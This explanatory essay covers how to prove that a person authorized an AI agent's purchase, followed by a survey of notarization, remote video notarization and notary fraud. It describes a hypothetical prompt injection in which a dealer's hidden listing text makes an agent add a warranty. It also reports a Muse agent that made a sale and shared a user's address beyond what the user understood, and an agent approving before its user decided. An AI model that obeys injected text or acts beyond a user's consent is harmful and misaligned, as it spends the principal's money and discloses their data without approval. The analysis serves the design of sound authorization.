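# Proving that a person authorized what an AI agent did

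## What has to be proved

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions through tools or a person's accounts, such as sending an email, filling a shopping basket or paying a bill. The person it acts for is the principal. If the principal later disputes an action, a merchant, a bank or a land registry has to decide whether to accept it as the principal's own. Lawyers and engineers call the one who decides the relying party, and proof of authorization is the evidence that party needs to decide. OpenAI's Dots have their own computer and use the apps a person connects, according to the company's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once its owner approves. Meta's Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips for its user, according to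 Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent* (2026).

Suppose Ana tells an agent to buy a used van for at most $18,000. The agent pays a dealer $15,400 for a van and $2,000 for a non-refundable warranty, $17,400 in total. Ana says she never agreed to a warranty. The dealer replies that her agent accepted it, paid from her account and stayed under her limit, which can be true even if Ana is right.

### The claims inside "Ana authorized this"

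The sentence "Ana authorized this" combines at least eight claims, and they can fail separately. In a version of the sale where nothing goes wrong, Ana reads a screen on her own phone that lists the van at $15,400 and the non-refundable warranty at $2,000. She understands both, nobody is pressuring her, and she taps "approve". The agent pays for exactly that within a few hours, and everyone keeps an accurate record. Changing one of these facts at a time shows how each claim can fail.

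1. *It was Ana.* Her brother, who knows her PIN, picks up the phone, reads the screen, understands it and approves. Somebody did everything a careful buyer should do, but it was the wrong person.
2. *She took part herself.* Ana reads the screen, likes the offer and decides to accept it after dinner. The agent, working in a browser where she is still signed in, clicks "approve" before then. The account is hers and so is the opinion, but the click is not.
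3. *She saw the terms that mattered.* The screen reads "Van, total $17,400" and the warranty sits behind a link. Ana knows perfectly well what a non-refundable warranty is; nobody showed her this one. Car dealers were hiding add-ons long before AI agents existed. An April 2025 draft of California's SB 766, on LegiPlex, recognizes consent to a dealer's charge only where the buyer gives it after, and close to, a clear written disclosure. The dealers' association NIADA adds that the bill makes dealers state the total price and say that any add-on is voluntary.
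4. *She understood them.* The warranty is on the screen, but Ana takes "non-refundable" to mean that she cannot cancel once she has made a claim.
5. *Nobody coerced her.* A relative who wants the van stands beside her and tells her what will happen if she refuses. The tap, the fingerprint and the log entry look the same as they would if she were alone.
6. *The act fell within what she approved.* She approves the van at $15,400 and nothing else, and the agent adds the warranty at checkout.
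7. *The approval was still in force.* Ana approves at noon and changes her mind at one. By then her agent has handed the payment to a second agent, which never gets the message and pays at two. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this failure: a revocation partway through a delegated task may not reach every agent working on it, and data that has already gone out does not come back.
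8. *Nobody has altered the record.* Ana approves everything and later regrets it, and someone with access to the stored copy deletes the warranty line. Her approval was sound, but the dealer can no longer show it.

In the dispute as Ana tells it, there was no approval screen, only her one-line instruction. So the argument is about what she saw and what the instruction covered. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they ask whether an act was in scope, which are whether the act followed the rules and whether it was what the user wanted. The first is a matter of arithmetic here, since $17,400 is less than $18,000. The second can't be answered from the price limit, because "a used van for at most $18,000" might mean a van at that price or a budget for getting a van on the road, including any sensible extras.

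Ana's bank is in a worse position than the dealer because it has only the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Better payment records help with part of this. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a Google protocol whose records can show what information each participant received, which would help establish whether Ana saw the warranty. But according to the article's headline, such tracking doesn't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

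Something close to Ana's complaint has already happened. In September 2026 a Muse user, Matt Robb, posted screenshots of a Facebook Marketplace sale in which the agent had negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, shared Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Robb had not realized that anyone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Meta was investigating and that nobody could yet say whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or had used ones that Robb had already given. If Muse exceeded its permissions, the fault lies in the software's limits. If it did not, the limits worked and Robb had not understood what he was agreeing to.

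### Authentication, authorization and consent

Authentication establishes who or what is at the other end of a connection. Ana's fingerprint authenticates her to her phone, and a secret stored with the agent authenticates the agent to her bank. In engineering, authorization is the decision about whether that party may do a particular thing, which software makes by comparing the request with a set of rules. Consent is a person's free and informed agreement to something.

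The van example shows how authentication, authorization and consent differ. If the agent tries to pay $19,000, which is over Ana's limit, the bank can be certain the agent is hers and still not authorize the payment. If Ana sees the $19,000 van and agrees to buy it but forgets to raise her limit, she has consented to a purchase that is not authorized. The purchase she disputes is harder to classify, because the software authenticated the agent and correctly applied its own rules in authorizing the payment, but Ana may not have consented to any warranty. In ordinary speech "authorized" covers all eight claims, but in a server log it usually covers only the comparison with the rules, so a dealer who produces a log entry reading "authorized" has proved much less than the ordinary meaning suggests.

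Even authorization in the narrow sense is harder to prove than it looks. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues that authentication and delegation may both be necessary for authorization, but neither is enough to show that a concrete request is authorized. Proof that Ana gave the agent power to buy vans does not show that this payment meets her conditions. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof that ties each request to the policy it has to satisfy. The dealer could use such a proof to show that the payment obeyed the $18,000 limit. The warranty would still pass, because Ana's policy never mentioned warranties.

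Timing also complicates consent. Traditionally, a person consents to an act, and the consent ends once the act is done. An agent takes many steps toward a goal, and a person who agrees to the goal has not reviewed those steps. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant and the booking falls through, so the address has already been disclosed before the agent tries a restaurant the user might have preferred. *Delegation Rights* (2026) responds with a demanding standard: authorization must be explicit, granular, specific to a task and revocable, and the user must know which actions are permitted and which need separate confirmation. Ana's instruction was specific to a task but did not state what needed confirmation.

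Muse's shopping feature partly separates access from authorization. Connecting a store gives the agent access, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, each purchase still needs its own approval, even if the shopper has saved a payment method.

### Why formalities exist

Courts faced this problem long before computers, because people say many things they don't mean to be held to, and courts need a way to pick out the commitments. The traditional answer is a formality, such as a written document, a witness, a wax seal, or a notarial act, in which an official checks and certifies who is signing. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained what formalities are for in "Consideration and Form" (1941). Consideration is something given in return for a promise, which common-law courts look for before they enforce the promise. Fuller treated it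 partly as a form, like a seal.

Kennedy (2000), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, summarizes Fuller's three reasons for requiring a form. A form produces good evidence of what people agreed. It also makes them think carefully before they commit themselves, which is its cautionary function. Finally, it clearly separates promises that courts will enforce from those they will not, so that people can plan around the difference; Fuller called this the channeling function. *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a CALI contracts casebook, lists four functions because it separates a deterrent function from the cautionary one.

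A paper contract with a separate signature line for the warranty would do all of this at once. Purchases by agents tend to separate these functions. The software can log everything, so there may be more evidence than any paper sale produced. But people use agents to avoid stopping to think about each step, and nothing in Ana's day marked the moment when browsing became a binding purchase.

ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature for OpenAI's agents, restores the pause before a purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) describes how the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Over time, OpenAI expects to let users set spending limits, categories and time periods and approve purchases in advance,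 with "clear records of authorization". There would still be evidence of authorization, but the pause would move from the purchase to the setting of the limits, which is exactly where Ana went wrong. A legislature can also put the pause after the sale. According to *Senator Allen Delivers Needed Transparency and Consumer Protections for Car Shoppers*, from the senator's office, SB 766 gives used-car buyers a three-day cooling-off period, effective October 1, 2026.

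Legal forms can also lose their meaning through routine use. The casebook reprints a 1982 passage by the contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg on the seal, which once involved hot wax and an object that stood for its owner. Anyone who went through that ritual knew it was serious. Over time a printed "L.S." came to count as a seal, though few signers knew what the letters meant. Courts and legislatures then took away the seal's legal force. In *In re Greene* (1930) a federal judge in New York refused to enforce a sealed promise of $1,000 a month, remarking that the seal would have settled the matter a hundred years earlier. An "approve" button that people tap forty times a week could lose its meaning in the same way. Fuller warned that a legal form, like a language, is dangerous to people who do not know what it does.

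A drawback of strictness, Kennedy points out, is that a promise made without a legally required form is void, however plain the person's intention. A buyer who wanted the warranty would lose it over a missing signature. Fuller proposed dropping the extra form where the situation already supplies the evidence, the caution and the clear line. By that reasoning, a weekly grocery order needs very little formality, less than the purchase of a $17,400 van.

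### Keys, signatures, hashes and credentials

The digital signature is the electronic counterpart of the seal. It requires a key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. Ana's phone keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public key would take more computing power than anyone has.

Signing usually goes through a hash, which is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a message. Changing a single character of the message gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two messages that share one. To sign a message *m*, the phone computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key:

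*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*). Unless someone has forged the signature, which is computationally infeasible, the check succeeds only if *s* was made from that exact message with the matching private key. If *m* is "van $15,400; warranty $2,000, non-refundable" and the dealer later changes 2,000 to 1,000, the check fails. Signatures therefore give strong evidence that nobody has edited a record, but they can't be used to detect that someone has deleted the whole record.

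A public key does not show who holds it. A credential is a signed statement by an issuer that supplies such information about the holder. For example, a licensing office might sign a statement that the holder of a particular public key is Ana, born on a particular date. The relying party can check the office's signature but has to trust that the office identified the right person. Access tokens and mandates are related to credentials. A service accepts an access token as proof that a program may use an account within stated limits, and a mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do.

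Engineers hope to achieve non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny having authorized or performed an act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) credits one delegation protocol with "key-holder non-repudiation". The qualifier matters because a valid signature proves that a key was used, but not who used it. If Ana's brother unlocked her phone, the signature would still be made with her key.

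### Prompt injection and the intent gap

An agent can also go wrong while every key stays safe. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys. A language model receives its user's instructions and the web pages it visits as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way of determining which parts to obey. Suppose the dealer's listing contains a line, in white letters on a white background, saying that shopping assistants must add the warranty to complete an order, and the agent adds it. The signature is valid, the total is under the limit and the log is accurate, but the instruction to buy the warranty came from the dealer.

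OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* tells administrators who use developer mode to connect custom apps to monitor for prompt injection. Monitoring may catch an attack, but a relying party who reviews a single purchase afterward has a harder task. *AI Identity* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how to verify that an agent's behavior reflects "genuine rather than hijacked reasoning". Existing tools solve parts of this problem. Secure hardware can attest that the right code ran, and cryptographic proofs can establish that a request was authorized, but an agent that obeys the dealer's hidden line passes both tests.

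*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between proving that a key delegated authority and proving that its owner meant the act that followed. According to the paper, more cryptography cannot close this gap. It might be closed by involving the person again when an action is costly, binding or hard to undo, or by formally proving that the final act necessarily falls within the original instruction. Only the first looks practical for the van, because "a used van" is not precise enough to prove anything about.

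*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* goes further and calls the verification of intent a category error. Nobody can observe what Ana was thinking, before or after the purchase, so on this view a system can only estimate what she wanted and should present the result as an estimate, with a confidence level. The paper gives "Verifiable Intent", a standard from Mastercard and Google, as an example of the hazard. It is right that minds can't be observed, but that is equally true with paper contracts, and courts enforce those by looking at what people saw, said and did. In Ana's case, those facts include whether the warranty was on the screen and whether she tapped the button herself. An 85 percent estimate that she wanted a warranty would be useful to her before the agent paid, but it could not be used afterward to decide whether the dealer can keep the $2,000.

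## What a notary checks, in person and by video

A notary is an official who performs notarial acts, and in the United States is usually an office worker or bank employee commissioned by the state. A land registry that receives a notarized deed has never met the seller, so it relies on the notary for evidence that the right person signed and seemed to be acting freely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on notaries, traces the modern office to England in the 13th and 14th centuries. Notaries worked only in person until 2011, when Virginia became the first state to let them work by video.

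Each state has its own notary law. Several have modernized theirs using the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018), called the uniform act below. Lawyers appointed by the states drafted it as a model for legislatures to adopt with any changes they choose.

### The in-person act, step by step

Suppose the dealer had asked Ana to sign a contract for the $2,000 warranty in front of a notary. Car warranties don't normally need one, but the example shows what each step of notarization could have settled. The dealer could not be the notary, because the uniform act bars notaries from acting on a document if they or their spouses are parties to it or have a direct beneficial interest in it. It is less clear whether the act bars the dealer's office manager. An Indiana bill of January 2026, listed in the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026),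 would also bar a party's officers, managers and agents.

Ana has to appear in person. She cannot phone, email a signed copy or send her brother. According to the drafters' notes, her presence lets the notary verify who she is and judge whether she is competent and is acting knowingly and voluntarily. Software signed in to her accounts could fill in the contract but could not appear before the notary, so the requirement also rules out one of the failures in the opening section, where Ana's agent clicked "approve" before she had decided.

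Next, the signer has to prove her identity. A notary who knows her personally can rely on that. Otherwise the uniform act requires "satisfactory evidence", which means an identity document or the oath of a credible witness, and a notary who still has doubts can ask for more. Personal knowledge leaves nothing to check later, and a dishonest notary can claim to know anyone, though a neighbor of ten years is hard to fool with a fake license. TACIR's *Protecting Tennesseans from Real Estate Fraud*, a January 2026 report by a state advisory commission, warns that relying on personal knowledge could make forgery easier. It describes California as the only state that stops notaries from relying on personal knowledge alone. A Virginia law that took effect on July 1, 2026 has since removed personal knowledge as a way of identifying signers. Rhode Island chose a different remedy in June 2026, which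 lets a notary turn away a signer who will not provide the information for identity proofing or will not pay for the proofing.

The notary also has to judge Ana's state of mind. Under the uniform act, a notary who is not satisfied that she is signing knowingly and voluntarily, or who doubts her capacity, may refuse to go on. The drafters' notes don't list questions for the notary to ask. Some states go further and require notaries to assess competence and willingness, according to the National Notary Association's *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* (2026). A notary might notice that Ana is confused about what she is signing, or that a relative keeps answering for her. If the relative threatened her in the car on the way over, the notary would probably not find out.

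The notary can then handle the signature in two main ways. In an acknowledgment, Ana declares to the notary that she signed the contract for the purpose stated in it. She may have signed it at home a week earlier, because the notary witnesses the declaration, not the signing. In a sworn statement, she swears that the document's contents are true and risks a perjury charge if she knows they are false. Deeds and contracts usually get an acknowledgment, since a promise to pay $2,000 is neither true nor false.

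The choice between them would matter in Ana's dispute. An acknowledged warranty contract would show that she signed it. If she had also sworn to the sentence "I have read the refund clause and know that I cannot get my money back", the dealer would have her oath that she saw and understood the term she now disputes. She could still have sworn this without reading the clause.

Under the uniform act's definition of an acknowledgment, a person who signs for somebody else also declares that she has proper authority to do so. The definition does not require the notary to investigate whether that authority exists.

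The notary completes a certificate stating what kind of notarial act took place, where and when, and then signs and stamps it. The uniform act replaces the old term "seal" with "official stamp" and allows an electronic image as well as a physical mark. The act also makes notaries responsible for keeping the stamping device away from other people.

In states that require a journal, the notary's last step is to record the act in it. The uniform act leaves that requirement to each state because its drafters heard strong arguments from notary associations, which wanted a journal of every act, and from others, who thought it an unnecessary burden. TACIR recommends that each entry give the date, time and type of act, a description of the document, the name, address and signature of each signer, the evidence of identity and any fee. California adds a thumbprint for certain documents. Because the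 notary keeps the journal, it survives if someone loses or alters the contract. The journal does not contain the contract itself, so an entry could show that Ana acknowledged a "vehicle service contract" on a particular afternoon, but not whether the price was $2,000 or $1,000.

### What states ask of their notaries

The reliability of a notary's check depends partly on the notary's training. According to TACIR, 19 states require training before a first commission for in-person work, and 15 of those also require an exam. Another 11 require only an exam, and the remaining 20 require neither. No state requires more than six hours of training. The National Notary Association says half of jurisdictions require training, but it also counts training for electronic and online work. The association, which represents notaries and recommends a six-hour course for all of them, estimates that the average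 state's notary law now takes 63 minutes to read, up from 23 in 2000. Most states cap the fee at $5 to $10 per act or signature, so a thorough interview is unlikely.

State rules on journals vary just as much. TACIR counts 24 states that make notaries keep their journals for ten years. According to the National Notary Association's *New Notary Laws*, Utah requires notaries commissioned on or after May 6, 2026, to keep a journal. Virginia's 2026 law makes notaries keep a record of each non-electronic act for five years.

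Tennessee has much stricter rules for online notaries than for in-person ones. In-person notaries need no training or exam, have to make a journal entry only if they charge a fee, and can discard the journal whenever they like. Online notaries must complete training and pass an exam, a rule that took effect on January 1, 2026, and must keep an electronic record of each act for at least five years. So if Ana signed the warranty in Tennessee by video, there would be a trained notary and a five-year record, but if she signed it in person there might be neither. TACIR recommends closing most of this gap by requiring in-person notaries to take a training course, keep a journal and retain it for at least five years. It also recommends that they identify signers from a government-issued credential, or through a witness who has one.

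### What the certificate leaves out

A notary certifies only facts about the signing. The certificate on Ana's warranty contract would not show that the warranty was worth $2,000, that the dealer would honor it, that the contract described the van correctly, or that Ana knew what "non-refundable" meant. The notary may not have read past the signature page. A notary who was not a lawyer could not explain the refund clause to Ana even if she asked, because the uniform act forbids them to give legal advice or draft legal documents. The rule protects the public from unqualified legal help, but it also prevents the only neutral person in the room from clearing up Ana's misunderstanding.

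Two New York bills would change this for home sales. They would require the notary to hold a set conversation, called a colloquy, with the owner to determine that the owner understands the transfer. Neither had passed either chamber by July 2026.

In most of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary's main job is to explain the document. Civil-law notaries, as they are called in these countries, are trained lawyers who hold a public office, draft the document and owe advice to both sides. Under Germany's Notarization Act, the notary has to find out what the parties want, clarify the facts, explain the legal consequences and put the parties' declarations into clear words. The notary then reads the document aloud, and the parties approve and sign it. A consumer who buys a home from a business should normally have the draft two weeks beforehand. This procedure serves all the functions that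 Fuller gave to legal forms, including making people pause to think. Ana would have heard the word "non-refundable" read aloud and been told what it meant. She would also have paid much more than $10, and the parties would have had to wait for an appointment. Because of that cost and delay, these legal systems reserve the procedure for things like land and companies.

The difference confuses immigrants to the United States, who may assume that an American notary is a lawyer, as a *notario* is in their home country. The uniform act therefore prohibits notaries from acting as immigration consultants and requires a disclaimer in any advertisement for their services. Virginia raised its penalties for this kind of deception in July 2026.

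Louisiana, whose private law comes from the French and Spanish traditions, has kept a version of the civil-law authentic act, a document the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses. In May 2026 its legislature asked the state's law institute to study how people might execute authentic acts by video.

### The same act by video

Remote online notarization, or RON, takes place over a live video call and adds checks that most in-person notarizations lack. Section 14A of the uniform act, set out in the Uniform Law Commission's *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts*, requires technology that lets the notary and the signer communicate simultaneously by sight and sound. If the notary does not know the signer, they usually rely on identity proofing, in which a third party gives the notary a way to verify identity. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2158* (2026)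 keeps the uniform act's definition, under which the third party reviews personal information from public or private data sources. A summary by the Uniform Law Commission specifies at least two different types of check and lists three options: questions that only the real person is likely to answer correctly, biometric identification, and credential analysis.

Virginia's statute, for example, requires the notary to confirm what they see on the video call through a credible witness or at least two of four other methods, according to DLA Piper's *RON technology does not replace notarial duties* (2022). The four methods are analysis of an unexpired government identity document with a photograph and signature, an earlier in-person identity check that meets a federal specification, a digital certificate that the signer unlocks with biometric data or a federal-standard identity card, and any other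 method approved in the state's guidance. Until July 2026, personal knowledge of the signer was also an option.

In credential analysis, Ana photographs her driver's license and a service examines the images for signs of forgery or alteration. The Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *Identity Proofing Guidance* requires images of both sides of a license, or of the identity page of a passport. Because the analysis only checks whether the card looks genuine, a person or software still has to compare its photograph with the face on the screen to check that the card belongs to the person holding it.

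Knowledge-based authentication is a quiz about the signer's own life. A service draws the questions from public and private databases, and they might cover an old address or the lender on a past car loan. Many states look for the details to MISMO, the standards body of the American real estate finance industry, which released MISMO's *Remote Online Notarization (RON) Standards V1* (2019) for regulators, lenders, title insurers and technology companies. The Wisconsin guidance gives MISMO's recommended numbers:

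- five questions
- at least five possible answers to each
- at least four correct, a pass mark of 80 percent
- two minutes for the whole quiz

These numbers stop a stranger who guesses. With five choices per question, the probability of getting at least four right by chance is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0067

or about one in 150. The protection falls quickly as the impostor learns more. Someone who knows two of the answers and guesses the rest passes about 10 percent of the time, someone who knows three passes 36 percent of the time, and someone who knows four always passes. Ana's brother probably knows where she used to live and who financed her last car. The time limit works out at 24 seconds a question, which leaves little room for research but is plenty for anyone who already has her credit file open.

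In June 2024, MISMO released a second version of the standards for public comment, with changes to the identity verification requirements (MISMO, 2024), so platforms may not all use the same quiz. Some may use biometrics instead, typically comparing a live image of the signer's face with the photograph on the identity document. The brother would find that much harder to pass, although he could try using software that imitates her face.

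After these checks Ana joins the video call. The notary receives the results, but according to the DLA Piper note, they are only aids and the notary still has to verify identity independently. California's statute requires continuous, synchronous sound and picture, clear enough for everyone to see and understand each other, and the notary has to end the session if the connection doesn't meet this standard. According to CalMatters' *AB 1977* (2026), the law treats such an appearance as satisfying any state requirement to appear before a notary.

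It is harder for a notary to judge over video than in person whether someone is acting freely. A relative who wants the van can stand behind the laptop, out of the camera's view. Video may also be becoming less reliable for confirming who is there. The California committee's analysis notes that AI software can already put another person's face on the user during an ordinary Zoom or Teams call, and that it is "unclear for how long" the law can treat video as equivalent to meeting in person.

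Tampering is easier to detect in an electronic document than in a paper one. Someone can replace page two of a paper contract after the signing. The uniform act requires tamper-evident technology on electronic records, usually a digital signature, so a swapped page would show.

The uniform act also requires an audio-visual recording of every remote notarization. DLA Piper points out that the recording captures what each participant said and what each webcam showed. For an in-person notarization, the only evidence may be one line in a journal. The first American lawsuit over a remote notarization apparently used the recording to argue that the notary had been careless. A recording would also let Ana show that nobody mentioned the refund clause, or let the dealer show that she read it aloud.

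Recordings only help if they still exist when a dispute arises. Tennessee requires records of online acts to be kept for at least five years, and a failed Georgia bill would have required ten for recordings. Either period would cover a dispute over a van, but a deed can be contested decades later. Companies that store the recordings can also close. A platform or storage company that stops serving California must give its notaries at least 30 days' notice, and AB 1977, which became law in September 2026, requires notice to the state as well. Notaries must get a reasonable opportunity to download their records.

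Since August 2022, founders of a private limited company in Germany have been able to appear before a notary by video, on a system run by the Federal Chamber of Notaries. The founder holds a national identity card, or another approved electronic identity, against a phone and enters a PIN. The notary also receives the photograph stored on the chip of an official document and compares it with the face on the screen. Identity rests on a key and a photograph that a government issued, rather than on a quiz about facts that a relative might know. The notary still reads the deed aloud and explains it, and the founders sign with electronic signatures of the highest grade in European law. When the scheme began, it covered certain company matters, and land sales still had to be notarized in person.

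### Where remote notarization is lawful

Published counts of the American states that allow RON differ, mostly because they count different things. *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* reports that 48 states had adopted it by 2025. Motto (2026), writing for Proof, a company that sells online notarization, first gives the count as 49 states and the District of Columbia in *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* Later on the same page, Motto gives a more careful breakdown as of late 2025: laws in effect in 42 states, laws passed but not yet in effect in California, Massachusetts and North Carolina, and no RON law in Alabama, Connecticut, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina.

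Of these figures, 42 is the most useful to a signer who wants to know which notaries can work online today, though some states don't fit neatly into the categories. North Carolina's notaries can still use emergency video rules from the pandemic, which the state has extended until July 2027 or until it approves its first permanent platform. Alabama, which is listed as having no law, passed an act in April 2026 that prohibits remote notarization of deeds in certain transactions starting in October.

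Georgia still does not authorize notarization by video. Its Senate Bill 8 would have required multi-factor identity checks, ten-year retention of recordings and a $2,000 bond. The House passed it in March 2026, but it failed in the Senate on a 26–26 vote on April 2, according to the Georgia Bankers Association's *Happenings at the State Capitol* (2026). The bill also covered the unauthorized practice of law, and banks feared those provisions would expose them to severe penalties, so the vote is not a good measure of senators' views on video notarization. The Judicial Council of Georgia's *Summary of Enacted Legislation 2026* (2026) confirms that the session was the second of a two-year cycle and that unpassed bills do not carry over to 2027. The National Notary Association's *July 2026 Notary news from around the country* (2026) still described the bill as moving forward, three months after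 it failed.

A 2023 California law authorizes RON but forbids the state's notaries to perform it until the Secretary of State finishes the supporting technology project, which is due by January 1, 2030. RON could start earlier if the project is finished early, or later if the Secretary of State notifies the legislature and the governor by January 1, 2029 that the project needs more time. AB 1977 did not change this timetable.

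Someone in Georgia or California can still sign by video before a notary from another state. States generally recognize one another's notarial acts, and California's statute expressly does so. Motto concludes that all 50 states accept remotely notarized documents, but also reports that Connecticut prohibits RON for local real estate closings, even by out-of-state notaries, and that a bank or other recipient may have its own policy. *Warner, Cramer Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Authorize Remote Online Notarizations Nationwide* (2025), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, however, describes recognition as varying between states. The bill would set national minimum standards and require states to recognize each other's remote acts. It had not left committee by July 2026.

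Utah is experimenting with letting its counties accept digitally authenticated records in place of traditionally notarized documents. Counties have had this authority since May 2026, under standards set by the state.

### Which claims a notarial act supports

The opening section split "Ana authorized this" into eight claims. The table matches them to the steps of a notarial act, assuming an honest notary who follows the rules.

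| Step | Strong support | Weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing in the same room | She took part herself | Nobody coerced her |
| Appearing by live video | None | She took part herself; nobody coerced her |
| Comparing an identity card with her face, in the room | It was Ana | None |
| Credential analysis and a face comparison by video | None | It was Ana |
| Knowledge-based questions | None | It was Ana |
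| The notary's judgment of her state of mind | None | She understood the terms; nobody coerced her |
| Signing or acknowledging the document | She took part herself | She saw the terms that mattered |
| Paper certificate, stamp and journal | None | Nobody altered the record |
| Tamper-evident seal | Nobody altered the record | None |
| Session recording | None | It was Ana; she took part herself; she saw the terms that mattered; nobody coerced her |

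Some of these grades are debatable. Credential analysis may catch a forged license that a notary would accept in person, and combining it with a quiz and a live call is stronger than using any of the three alone. It gets a weak grade here because every part of it reaches the notary through a camera and a network that the signer controls. A German-style identity chip would get a better grade. The recording gets no strong grades because it has the same limits as the video, but it is the only step that lets a judge review what the notary saw.

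The table leaves out the claims that the act fell within what Ana approved and that her approval was still in force. For most of the history of notaries, these hardly came up. When an owner signs a deed to sell a house, the document describes the sale itself, so the act can hardly differ from what the owner approved. But when someone instructs an agent, the acts come later and nobody has written them down yet. If Ana had gone to a notary with the sentence "buy a used van for at most $18,000", the certificate would prove that she gave the instruction, but it would not help anyone decide whether the instruction covered a warranty, or whether she had changed her mind by the time the agent paid.

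## How notarization has failed

A notarized document can misrepresent what the named signer authorized in four ways. Someone may forge the notary's stamp or signature. An impostor may fool a genuine notary. A notary may skip the checks, through carelessness or to please an employer. Or the real signer may be tricked or threatened into signing in front of an honest notary. Most documented cases concern land, since one deed can transfer an entire house and the owner of an empty lot may not notice for years.

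### Forged seals

TACIR begins its report with an attempt to steal Graceland, Elvis Presley's house in Memphis. A few months after his daughter Lisa Marie Presley died in January 2023, her family received a claim for $3.8 million she had supposedly borrowed in 2018. The papers included a deed of trust, which pledges land as security for a loan, with her signature and a Florida notary's. Lisa Jeanine Findley, a Missouri woman with a long history of fraud, had forged both signatures and invented the loan and the lender. According to the Justice Department, Findley threatened to auction the house unless the family paid or settled. A notice in a Memphis newspaper announced the sale for May 23, 2024, and Elvis's granddaughter sued to stop it. A judge halted the auction, and Findley was later sentenced to four years and nine months in prison, as CBS News' *Woman who tried to sell Elvis Presley's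 Graceland sentenced* reports.

None of the steps in the previous section took place. Nobody appeared before the Florida notary or showed a license, so no notary had a chance to notice anything odd. The materials for such a forgery are easy to get. Tennessee does not require people who buy a notary's seal to prove that they hold a commission, although many retailers ask for proof. Counties also publish deeds online with the stamps and signatures of real notaries, which a forger can copy.

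Eleven arrests in Southern California in March 2026 may be another example. The indictment, as summarized in the IRS's *Two foreign nationals among 11 arrested on charges they used stolen identities* (2026), alleges that between January 2021 and May 2023 the group stole the identities of elderly homeowners, made counterfeit identity documents and took out loans from private lenders against the victims' houses. The loss was about $6 million of the $17.4 million the group tried to get. The LAPD's *Operation Hard Money Results in 11 Arrests in Mortgage Fraud Case* (2026) adds that the investigation started with a $5.7 million loan and that the victims were all over 70 and owned several properties with no mortgage.

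The National Notary Association says the group used forged notary seals. The IRS release says only that the defendants had the loan papers "fraudulently notarized" and signed by people posing as the owners, which could also mean that the impostors deceived or paid a real notary.

In a Utah case closer to Ana's van, prosecutors allege that a used-car dealer put counterfeit notary stamps on title papers to make hail-damaged cars look undamaged. Several of the notaries told investigators that they had never notarized the papers. The alleged scheme came to light only because duplicate title applications turned up after a major hailstorm.

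An impostor can also impersonate the notary. The American Land Title Association (ALTA) represents title insurers, which cover buyers and lenders against defects in ownership. It describes a scam in which the "seller" of a vacant lot refuses to sign in person, asks for a remote notary, then impersonates that notary and sends falsified papers to the title company. Better identity checks by notaries would not prevent this kind of fraud, which may be more common than deceiving a real notary. According to MBA NewsLink's *New Study Finds Increase in Seller Impersonation Fraud*, a 2024 survey of title companies found that the most common notarization problems were fake notary credentials (43 percent) and real credentials used without permission (31 percent).

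### Impostors in front of a real notary

Mohan Fang was abroad in 2021 when a woman posing as her sold her property in King County, Washington. The woman signed the deed by video before a notary commissioned in Virginia. Fang sued the notary, the notary's employer and the title company for negligence, in the first American lawsuit over a remote notarization. According to DLA Piper's summary of the complaint, the notary asked the woman to hold her license up to the camera, but the image was too unclear to read, and the notary never asked to see the back. Fang also alleged that the woman's answers showed she was an impostor and that the notary did not listen to them.

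The complaint does not mention whether the woman went through the credential analysis and personal-history quiz that usually accompany a remote notarization, so it is unclear from the case whether those checks failed or nobody ran them. A court returned the property to Fang on January 6, 2022. Her negligence claims were due for trial that November, and no published account seems to give their outcome.

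Impostors can now use a live face swap to pose as a property owner on a video call with a notary, rather than relying on a blurry picture. *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025), written for the Virginia legislature, explains how this works. Software maps a picture of the owner onto the impostor's face as the impostor moves and speaks, and a filter changes the voice. A "virtual camera" then sends the result to the video platform as if it came from an ordinary webcam. The notary compares the face on the screen with the one on the license and may find a perfect match, since the impostor chose both.

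In April 2026 someone reportedly tried this in the sale of a vacant lot in Maryland worth about $100,000. According to HousingWire's *'An endless battle'*, the identity-checking company Proof stopped the attempt during a remote notarization. Proof is the only source for the story, and it sells the detection software. One of its product managers showed the reporter a live face swap that had taken 15 minutes to set up with ordinary commercial programs, and Proof's software flagged it within seconds. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is easy, but weak evidence of how many fakes get past the detector, because Proof was testing its product against its own fake.

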